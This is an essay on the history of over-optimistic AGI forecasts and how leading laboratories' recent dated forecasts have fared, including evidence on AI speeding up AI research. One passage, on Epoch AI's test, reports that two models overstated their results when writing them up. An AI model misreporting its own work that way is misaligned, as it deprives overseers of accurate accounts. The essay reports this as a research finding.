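Most people expect to finish their own work sooner than they do, even when they know that their earlier estimates were too short. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. It fits the contrast between the cautious survey of 2009 and OpenCog's roadmap, and it may explain part of the AGI record. Other explanations may include mistakes peculiar to AI, pressure from funders, the kind of person who starts such a project, and a lack of feedback.

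How to correct a builder's forecast depends on which explanation is right. Readers can multiply the promised time by some factor if the builder honestly underestimated routine delays, but that won't help if the builder made up the date to win a grant or if the method can't work at all.

### The planning fallacy

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis to predict when they would finish. Each student gave a best guess, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The theses took 55.5 days on average.

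| Assumption | Average prediction | Students who finished in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 49% |

The average thesis took 1.6 times as long as the best guess, and about half the students missed even their worst-case date. The true average was longer still, because the 55.5-day average leaves out four students who had not finished two semesters later. The predictions still had some value, since students who expected to take longer than the others usually did.

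Four more experiments by Buehler and colleagues help narrow down the cause. In one, students named tasks they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They felt 74% sure of their dates for schoolwork but met only 37% of them. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the others, so the students probably weren't just trying to look good.

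In another experiment, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 3% were about problems that might come up and 1% were about problems they'd had before. They tended to blame an earlier delay of their own on things that were unlikely to happen again, but a friend's delay on more lasting causes.

Reminding students of their past experience did not stop them from being too optimistic about a new task. Students who received no reminder predicted that they would finish a short computer assignment in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Students who had just described how close to deadlines they usually finished predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. The optimistic bias disappeared only when students also had to write a plausible story in which they finished the new assignment as late as usual. Even then, their individual predictions were no more accurate,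 because some were now too pessimistic. Outsiders who predicted when other students would finish were also too pessimistic, guessing 8.5 days on average.

Goertzel was in much the same position as the reminded students. In 2001, he admitted that he had twice been wrong about being nearly finished, and right after that he forecast a working system within two years.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blame such errors on the "inside view", in which people predict by thinking through their own plan. Someone taking the "outside view" ignores the plan and asks how similar projects turned out. The web page *Kahneman's planning anecdote* reprints their best-known example. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. After a year, each member wrote down how much longer a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged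 from 18 to 30 months.

Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from that stage on. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten more years. He thought this team was slightly below average. Nobody disputed the figures or acted on them. The team finished about eight years later, a slippage ratio of 4 against the middle estimate of 24 months. Simon's chess forecast has the same ratio, but one story can't show that such ratios are common.

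### How large are ordinary overruns?

*Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) reports results for 2,062 large investment projects. On average, dams cost 1.96 times their estimates, railways 1.40 times and roads 1.24 times. According to *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), nine out of ten very large projects go over budget, and this has not improved in 70 years.

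Delays are a better comparison with AGI forecasts than cost overruns, and even two notorious construction delays were proportionally smaller than the delay in Simon's chess forecast. Sydney's planners said in 1957 that the city's opera house would be complete early in 1963. It opened in 1973, so it took about 2.7 times as long as forecast. Montreal's mayor announced in 1969 that the stadium for the 1976 Olympics would have a retractable roof. The builders put the roof in place in 1989, so it took 2.9 times as long as forecast.

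Software projects are more like AI projects than construction projects are. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected estimated and actual costs for 4,677 computing projects. At least half cost about what was estimated or less, but the average was 1.8 times the estimate because a few projects went far over. One project budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

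They also fitted a curve to the delays of 962 projects. The curve covers projects that took more than 1.08 times as long as planned, and it implies that the share of these with a ratio above *r* is:

(*r* ÷ 1.08)^−2.3

- ratio above 2: 24%
- ratio above 4: 5%
- ratio above 6: 2%

By this standard, DARPA's trillion-operations-per-second computer, with a ratio of 1.9, was an ordinary late project. Simon's chess forecast falls in the worst twentieth of late projects. Cyc's crossover, with a ratio of 6.2, falls in the worst fiftieth, and other people reached it. A collection of famous forecasts will contain some extreme cases, so a few ratios like these don't prove that anything unusual happened.

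The planning fallacy doesn't explain why nobody reached some of the goals. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on cancelled projects, so we can't use their curve to estimate how often projects fail. More importantly, engineers know how to build a road, and even a very late road usually opens in the end. The planning fallacy can explain why Goertzel was too optimistic about when his team would finish the code, but not why the code could learn so little when it was nearly complete.

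Flyvbjerg often hears people argue that their project is too unusual to learn from others, which he calls uniqueness bias. AGI builders might make this argument because nobody had ever completed an AGI. He cites research in which managers who saw their computing projects as unique did significantly worse than others. His model of good practice is the Apollo programme, which NASA's engineers first estimated would cost $10 billion. Their superiors complained that they had assumed everything would work, and eventually asked Congress for $20 billion. Apollo stayed within that budget.

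However, NASA's leaders also argued that the basic knowledge and technology for a Moon landing already existed. Lenat believed much the same about common sense in 1985, and he was wrong. For AGI, the outside view could only give the odds of failure. Everyone who had tried by 1990 had failed, which was a good reason to doubt the next project but didn't help anyone choose a more realistic date.

### Mistakes peculiar to AI

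AI builders thought they were close partly because their programs worked. Most of these programs worked only on small problems, but their makers often treated each success as a first step toward general intelligence, which critics call the first-step fallacy.

Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. By the time Hillis joined as a graduate student, the mood had changed. "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that," he recalled, because the methods didn't seem to work on larger problems. Researchers had made the same mistake earlier with chess. According to a history Muehlhauser cites, the first AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought, overlooking the many brilliant people who play mediocre chess.

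Arithmetic shows why a small success can be misleading. Suppose a program searches for a proof by trying every possible sequence of steps. It has ten choices at each step and checks a million sequences a second.

- 5 steps: 10⁵ sequences, a tenth of a second
- 10 steps: 10¹⁰ sequences, almost three hours
- 20 steps: 10²⁰ sequences, about three million years

A program that finds five-step proofs instantly is still far from finding twenty-step proofs, though it may look a quarter of the way there. If there are ten choices at each step and computers double in speed every two years, searching one step further takes nearly seven years of hardware progress. Good heuristics help enormously. If they cut the choices from ten to three, the program can search all the twenty-step sequences in about an hour, but searching all the forty-step sequences would still take almost 400,000 years.

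As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the Dartmouth organisers knew well that exhaustive search is inefficient. Early researchers relied too much on heuristics to keep it under control. The growth of search explains the limits of early theorem provers and the General Problem Solver well. It explains Cyc's limits less well, since people typed in its knowledge by hand, and it has little to do with a robot vehicle mistaking a shadow for a log.

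Armstrong and colleagues offer a more sympathetic account of the Dartmouth proposal. The researchers who wrote it had spent years turning complicated problems into simple models and then improving the models, and intelligence looked like another problem of that kind. They may have taken an outside view but compared their project with the wrong past projects. Computers could also already do difficult mathematics, so it was natural to assume that they would soon manage English, which any child can learn.

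Drew McDermott, who later chaired the "AI winter" panel, thought researchers also fooled themselves with words. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), he complained about programmers giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he has yet to prove, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (reproduced in *Wishful mnemonics*, 2023). McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anybody still believed it understood anything.

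One of Cyc's facts was "Surgeons are doctors". If a programmer replaced the words consistently, so that the fact became "G17 are G52", Cyc could draw the same conclusions from it. But a visitor would no longer think of hospitals and scalpels, because most of those associations came from the visitor and not from Cyc. Similarly, when Lenat's earlier program AM produced a new concept, Lenat himself recognised it and named it.

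McDermott convincingly describes a bad habit. It is harder to show that the habit made anyone's predicted dates too early, because no builder seems to have blamed a missed deadline on a misleading name.

### Did builders exaggerate to get money?

Patrick Winston's remark that scarce funding had "locked" researchers into exaggeration suggests a less innocent explanation. The word "locked" fits because a group that makes honest promises will lose its grant to one that doesn't, even if neither wants to exaggerate.

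There is good evidence that people outside AI deliberately misstate their forecasts. A consultant told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why cost estimates for transport projects were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". In surveys, forecasters also name deliberate misstatement as a main cause of inaccurate forecasts, but not optimism. Optimism may still be important, since people may not notice their own.

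In 2003, Flyvbjerg and Kahneman argued about whether people misjudge their own projects because of honest optimism or deliberate misstatement, and they eventually agreed that both causes are real. They expect optimism to matter most when little is at stake, and misstatement to matter more when there is a lot of money or political pressure.

Funders can favor overly optimistic teams even when nobody is lying. Suppose two teams propose the same ten-year project, and one honestly believes it will take five. The funder will probably choose that team, and the project will finish five years late. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the unfittest". According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces their bias toward short estimates, while paying them to finish quickly increases it. None of the AGI projects seems to have paid anybody for accuracy.

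Among the AGI cases, DARPA's schedule fits this explanation best, because its director wanted dates to show to Congress and a manager made the researchers' targets more ambitious. Other cases fit it badly. The Dartmouth proposal was a request for money, yet it promised much less than Simon did in a banquet speech two years later. Goertzel's essay after Webmind closed also reads as if he had believed his own dates.

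A cynical forecaster would also have chosen later, safer dates. Armstrong and Sotala describe a theory that people say "15 to 25 years" because this makes their work sound relevant but can't be proved wrong during their current career. Lenat and Goertzel often promised results within five or ten years and were still working on the problem when those dates passed. However, explanations based on incentives can fit almost any date, since a short forecast could be meant to attract investors and a longer one to avoid embarrassment.

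### Who starts an AGI project?

Builders' forecasts can be much too early even if nobody exaggerates and the field as a whole is exactly right. Suppose 100 researchers estimate how long AGI will take, and their average estimate is correct at 40 years. Those who expect it sooner are more likely to start a project, so the average estimate among builders will probably be less than 40 years.

| Estimate | Researchers | Share who start a project | Founders |
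|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 25 years | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 40 years | 40 | 0% | 0 |
| 55 years | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| 70 years | 10 | 0% | 0 |

All 100 estimates average 40 years. The seven founders' estimates average (5 × 10 + 2 × 25) ÷ 7, or about 14 years, which gives a slippage ratio of 2.8. Journalists who interview only founders will conclude that AI researchers are very bad at forecasting.

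AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument about real researchers. It treats the gap of about two decades between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers as a rough upper limit on the effect. Part of the gap could have other causes, such as wishful thinking or AGI researchers knowing more about the subject.

The way people record predictions adds to the effect. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives a hypothetical example in which ten authors each write a book about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five have no reason to. If each prediction is placed at the middle of its decade, all ten average 2050, but the five in print average 2025.

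Selection continues after a project starts. Yudkowsky lost faith in his plan for a seed AI and stopped, while Lenat worked on Cyc for almost forty years, so the longest records tend to come from the most persistent optimists. But selection does not explain why Lenat kept setting new dates after the old ones had passed. If he had started only because his first guess of how long Cyc would take happened to be too low, ten years of slow progress should have led him to correct it.

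### Experts without feedback

Armstrong and colleagues approach the problem from research on expert judgement, which suggests that the nature of the task matters more than who the expert is. Experts tend to do well when:

- they face similar cases again and again,
- they soon find out whether they were right,
- they can break the problem into parts,
- they can analyse it objectively, and
- other experts agree about what they are looking at.

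A weather forecaster can make 365 predictions a year and check each one the next day. A builder who makes ten-year forecasts might see the results of four in a career, and each will probably concern a different design. Armstrong and Sotala list ten favourable conditions, but forecasting AGI clearly meets only one, which is that people expect some errors.

They also distinguish "grind", work that people already know how to do, from "insight". Managers who aren't directly involved can often estimate quite well how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be proved. If AGI needed even a few insights of that kind, a schedule based on programming work was bound to be unreliable.

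A lack of feedback can explain why forecasts were inaccurate, but not why they were so often too early. Experts who are guessing should err in both directions. Feedback also doesn't reliably prevent optimism. Road builders find out what every road costs and still go over budget, and the computing projects' overruns did not shrink between 2002 and 2014. The lack of feedback seems more likely to have left other errors uncorrected than to have caused them.

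### Can the record tell the explanations apart?

The most useful cases are builders who were not over-optimistic, because each explanation implies that we should find them in a different place.

| Explanation | Who should avoid over-optimism | Case that fits | Case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | People judging others' projects, or applying past delays to their own plan | AGI researchers in 2009, whose Turing test date for the field was late | DARPA's vision researchers, who were cautious about their own work |
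| First steps and misleading names | People who have tried their methods on full-sized problems | DARPA's vision researchers | Lenat after ten years of Cyc |
| Funding pressure | People with secure money, or speaking privately | DARPA's vision researchers, before managers changed their schedule | Goertzel, who seems to have believed his dates |
| Selection | People who joined for reasons other than AGI being near | The builders of Soar and ACT-R, who wanted to explain human thinking and promised no dates | Lenat, whose later dates were also too early |
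| Lack of feedback | People whose errors anyone can count | DARPA's speech researchers | Most other builders, who missed in the same direction |

DARPA's vision researchers are the strongest evidence against explaining builders' misjudgments by the planning fallacy alone. If it were the whole explanation, the researchers should have been more optimistic than the manager they were negotiating with, because they were going to do the work. They were less optimistic. However, this was a single negotiation, and the researchers had their own reason to ask for easy targets.

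Comparing a person's forecasts for the field and for their own project cannot fully separate selection from the planning fallacy. In 2007 Goertzel thought that his project could reach AGI in five years with enough money and luck, while a well-funded field might need until 2020. If he had started his project only because he was optimistic about AI in general, both forecasts should have been about equally early. But people may also start projects because they overrate their own designs, which would produce the same gap as the planning fallacy. The two explanations differ mainly in what they predict after a missed date. The planning fallacy better explains repeated mistakes, since people who blame each delay on bad luck can make the same error again.

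Honest optimism is even harder to distinguish from funding pressure, because that would require comparing builders' public forecasts with private ones they made at the same time, and hardly any of those have survived.

Most of these explanations don't apply to I. J. Good, who had no AGI project of his own to plan or raise money for. He gave ranges and revised his dates, but they were still much too early. This may be a selection effect, if only the optimists of his day published dates. If it isn't, he underestimated the problem, which was much harder than it had looked from the early programs.

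## How today's laboratories' timelines have fared so far

Most of the explanations for the old errors should apply to anyone who runs an AGI project, including today's well-funded companies. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI have all made forecasts with dates, and a few of those dates have passed. These expired forecasts are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Most of them also looked only a year or two ahead, which is much easier than forecasting ten or twenty years ahead, as Simon and Minsky did.

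### Who writes the code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He said it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. The first deadline passed in September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

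He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, the forecast failed. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, only 47% of developers used AI tools every day. In 2026, Alphabet said AI generated 50% of new code at Google, which sells AI coding tools and was presumably ahead of the average company.

The forecast was much more accurate inside Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the code there and at several companies Anthropic worked with. If so, he was about right about his own company and wrong about everyone else, whereas Lenat and Goertzel had the opposite problem. Amodei could see what his own engineers were doing, and he seems to have assumed that other people would change their habits as fast.

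The share of code is also a weak measure of progress. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has modelled the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If people spend half their time on other work and it doesn't get faster, even instant coding can only double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, but the 90% figure clearly measures only code, not all the work involved.

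### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced two goals in a livestream. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reports that he thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Unlike Simon, Altman also gave a warning, writing on X that the company "may totally fail at this goal".

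On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had its intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of work by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents had worked less time in total than the staff. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

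Agents also succeeded more often in July than in January on most kinds of task. But somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

"Met on time" seems the right verdict, because a human intern who needs correcting during an afternoon's work is still an intern. But the goal was open to interpretation. Altman's announcement named no test that an outsider could run, and the definition OpenAI used in September was modest. The March 2028 goal, "a legitimate AI researcher", is just as open to interpretation, so it would help if OpenAI published a test well before then.

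Altman was more clearly right when he wrote in a June 2025 essay that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, which is a novel insight by any reasonable definition.

### "Late 2026 or early 2027"

Anthropic made its boldest dated forecast in March 2025, in recommendations to the White House. It expected "powerful AI" to emerge in "late 2026 or early 2027". Such a system could match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, work on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and other machinery through digital connections. Anthropic didn't say that it would build the first such system, so the forecast is about the field as a whole.

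The window is open until the spring of 2027. Some of the description already fits, since AI has proved theorems that would make any mathematician famous. Working time has also grown quickly. Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists METR's estimates of the longest software tasks that successive models can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need:

- GPT-4 (March 2023): 4 minutes
- o1 (December 2024): 40 minutes
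- GPT-5 (August 2025): 3 hours
- Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026): 12 hours

The increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings in 35 months. That is one doubling every four to five months.

The hardest part of the forecast to meet is Nobel-level ability in most disciplines. In November 2026, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. A system that good ought to be able to, because AI research is the discipline its builders know best. So the forecast had not come true by early December. If a system matching the whole description arrives at the start of 2028, the ratio will be about 1.5, which is an ordinary delay.

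### A date that hasn't moved

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had already been forecasting AGI for years. At the end of 2009 he wrote on his blog that 2025 was the single most likely year and that the average of his forecast was 2028. In a 2011 interview with Alexander Kruel, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided there was no war or other disaster. He was predicting the whole field's progress, so the accuracy of his forecasts doesn't depend on how DeepMind's own projects fared.

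Those dates are 7, 17 and 39 years after 2011. Each interval is about 2.3 or 2.4 times the one before, so the dates lie close to a log-normal curve, which is also the shape he described. That curve gives about a 45% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. As AGI hasn't arrived, his Brier score for that date would be about 0.2, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

One such score is weak evidence. More impressively, Legg still gave even odds of AGI by 2028 in interviews in 2023 and 2025. Over the same years, the median in large surveys of machine learning researchers moved toward his date. Goertzel, by contrast, pushed his dates back by about 25 years between 2001 and 2024. Legg could still be badly wrong. It is easier to stick to a date when it is far off, and he has only just reached the years when events could count against his forecast.

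### Misses at xAI and Google

Musk made the forecast that has most clearly failed. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", but no AI available in 2025 could do what the most capable people do across most kinds of work. He has also been slightly late with his own products. In July 2024 he said that Grok 3 would come out at the end of the year, and xAI released it in February 2025.

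Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been more careful about AGI. In 2025 he expected it in five to ten years, which nobody can test before 2030. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs with AI. In January 2025 he hoped to have such drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, but he missed that target and a year later moved the date to the end of 2026. Outsiders can check whether a trial has started, although a trial is not a step toward AGI.

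| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011: 50% chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Not yet | Open |
| Musk, March 2024: AI smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | No such system | Not met |
| Musk, July 2024: Grok 3 released | End of 2024 | February 2025 | Late, ratio about 1.3 |
| Hassabis, January 2025: AI-designed drugs in trials | End of 2025 | New date, end of 2026 | Not met |
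| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | About 90% at Anthropic by October, by his account; 50% at Google in 2026 | Roughly met at Anthropic, not met elsewhere |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Partly, in some fields | Open |
| Altman, June 2025: AI finds novel insights | End of 2026 | Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | Met on time |
| OpenAI, October 2025: research intern | September 2026 | In use across its research staff | Met on time, on a modest definition |
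| OpenAI, October 2025: automated researcher | March 2028 | Not yet | Open |

Today's laboratories have a mixed record, but a better one than the founders' or Cyc's. The comparison unfairly favors the laboratories because someone forecasting a year ahead already knows most of what the team is working on. Lenat might also have done well at predicting what Cyc would contain in twelve months.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

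The forecasts that are still open depend heavily on AI helping to build better AI. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic over eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

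The main public evidence is an index that combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

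METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the current speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Doubling a company's progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. The reasoning goes like this:

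1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two.
2. To double the total to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. They have to improve three times as fast. (If computing power contributed only a third of the old total, the answer would be 2.5.)
3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments, and experiments need computers. If the two matter equally, in a simple economic model, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much work.
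4. Good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so the figure today should be a little higher, perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which fits the answer surprisingly well. But the answer is very sensitive to the first number, the speedup in progress. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in the comparison across all developers, the same steps give a factor of about three before the last adjustment.

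The staff's own estimate of how much faster AI makes them is not much of a check either. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved since then, and METR (2026) has reported signs that newer ones do speed programmers up, but the experiment is still a good reason to doubt such estimates.

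### A milestone met by forecast

Anthropic has a written threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

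Unusually for a milestone, a company can reach this one just by changing its forecast. Lenat could have declared the crossover met in 1994 on the same basis. The rule makes sense for a warning system, since a warning is little use once the danger has arrived. But the announcement adds no evidence that the forecast is accurate. METR's measurement is much better evidence, and Cotra concluded from it that the company had already crossed the line.

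Unlike the earlier builders, Anthropic may have been slow to report its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. In a private version, Anthropic was less sure and thought it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. A company can have reasons to make its progress sound slow as well as fast, particularly if passing a threshold brings obligations.

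Outsiders had also expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, mentions that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop that Yudkowsky and Good described.)

### What the models still couldn't do

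Models did worse in other tests from the same months. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. Two of the models had never seen the human method. After thousands of dollars of experiments, the best attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and the best by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

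Researchers at Princeton got a similar result. Their project, CRUX, gave agents research questions that human scientists had answered but not yet published, then asked those scientists to judge the agents' two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists rejected both papers. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the researchers recorded their predictions before the runs. The record from before deep learning would be much easier to score if AGI builders had done the same.

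In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR also looked for a speed-up in the public record. It found one in mathematics and in the discovery of software flaws, but none in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, such as training a small language model in less time or improving the chess program Stockfish. Language models had contributed to two of the seven without visibly changing the rate of improvement. The companies keep their best training methods secret, so the public record could easily miss a speed-up inside them.

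These results are compatible because METR's assessment measured people and AI working as a team, while the Epoch and CRUX tests left the AI to do the research alone. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight helps explain the difference. Agents have taken over much of the grind, which is enough to speed up a laboratory. Training a better model also requires judging which expensive experiment to run next, and agents have shown less of that ability. Mathematics also needs insight but seems to be an exception, perhaps because a program can easily check a proof and the model can try again.

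### Errors in both directions

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey about where AI would be by the end of 2025. Most were junior AI professionals, and half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A review Epoch AI wrote with the survey's organisers compares the median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Error |
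|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Far too low |
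| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Far too high |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and the worst errors were in predicting how the world would react. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Even with the correct figure, growth of two to three times a year would have given revenue of at most about $19 billion.

The survey also found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later forecast the benchmarks about equally well, so such successes are limited evidence for anyone's AGI timeline. The disagreement over timelines is about how much the scores mean, so someone can predict next year's test scores correctly and still be wrong about AGI by decades.

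An earlier forecasting tournament had a similar pattern. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of supercomputers and the number of new papers. Across all the questions, he found no sign of bias.

Mainstream researchers have made some of the largest errors by being too cautious. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys by Katja Grace. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. In 2022 the median was 2037. AI did this by 2026, ten years after the first survey rather than fifty. Simon had predicted that much the same achievement would take ten years, and it took 69.

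The 2022 group did worse than the 2016 group on the smaller milestones. Nine had come true when Alexander wrote in 2023, all earlier than the 2022 group expected. ChatGPT reached five of these about three months after the survey, though respondents had put them four to ten years away. They had also given future dates for things AI could already do. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, which suggests that many people were picking a comfortable number of years ahead rather than a particular year.

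### The case for carrying the old record over

Today's builders have the same reasons to sound optimistic as their predecessors, with far more money at stake. Anthropic is asking investors to buy its shares, and every laboratory needs to raise enormous sums for computers. People who expect AGI soon are still the most likely to found or join an AGI company. A securities filing is written more carefully than a banquet speech because investors can sue over false statements, but that liability does little to make an honest guess more accurate.

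The goals are also still vague. "Powerful AI", "a legitimate AI researcher" and "smarter than any single human" are almost as open to dispute as "any work that a man can do". Amodei's forecast about code gave a percentage and a date but did not make clear whose code it covered.

The first-step fallacy also has a modern version. Benchmarks contain problems with clear answers, the kind on which models improve fastest. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures has clearly accelerated since 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. If the work that remains before AGI is more like DARPA's vision problem than its speech tests, fast progress on benchmarks could again mislead the people making it.

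### The case against

The first objection is that the old builders had almost nothing to extrapolate. Simon had a handful of programs in 1957, and Lenat was guessing when he expected the cost of each new article to fall more than two hundredfold. METR, by contrast, has measured a 180-fold increase in the length of task that models can complete. Trends can stop, but a forecaster who extends one has more evidence than Simon had. Among the old builders, DARPA's hardware planners came closest to extending a trend, and they did better than their colleagues.

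Another test is whether customers will pay, which Webmind and Cyc mostly failed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's filing shows that its revenue rose by about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which would still be almost a fivefold rise if it continued for a year. Customers also paid for expert systems in the 1980s, so revenue shows that a product is useful, not that it will become AGI. But today's customers are paying for one general system to do many kinds of work, while the expert system R1 only configured computer orders.

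The proofs of 2026 are harder to dismiss. Complexity theorists had been trying to settle the Unique Games Conjecture for more than twenty years, so it was neither a toy problem nor a test chosen to flatter the builders' programs. The old programs nearly always failed when moved from small problems to full-sized ones, but the new programs have succeeded at this, at least in mathematics.

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, dismissed worries about advanced AI in 2015. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he argues that the people who took transformative AI seriously early on have earned more trust than the institutions that ignored them. One example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose 2024 forecast of $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026 was too low. This record is a fair reason to listen to them. But Matthews was writing after a success, and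 a similar essay in 1995 could have listed several people who had been right about personal computers and were about to be wrong about Cyc. Matthews also mentions the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists, as a case where the same style of speculation went badly wrong.

I think the earlier builders' record is a better guide to today's forecasts about the rest of the way to AGI than to forecasts of a year or two about tasks that somebody can check.

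### The old warning signs

People should have worried about the old projects while they were still running, because outsiders couldn't test them, their dates kept changing, and their forecasts came with conditions that nobody could check.

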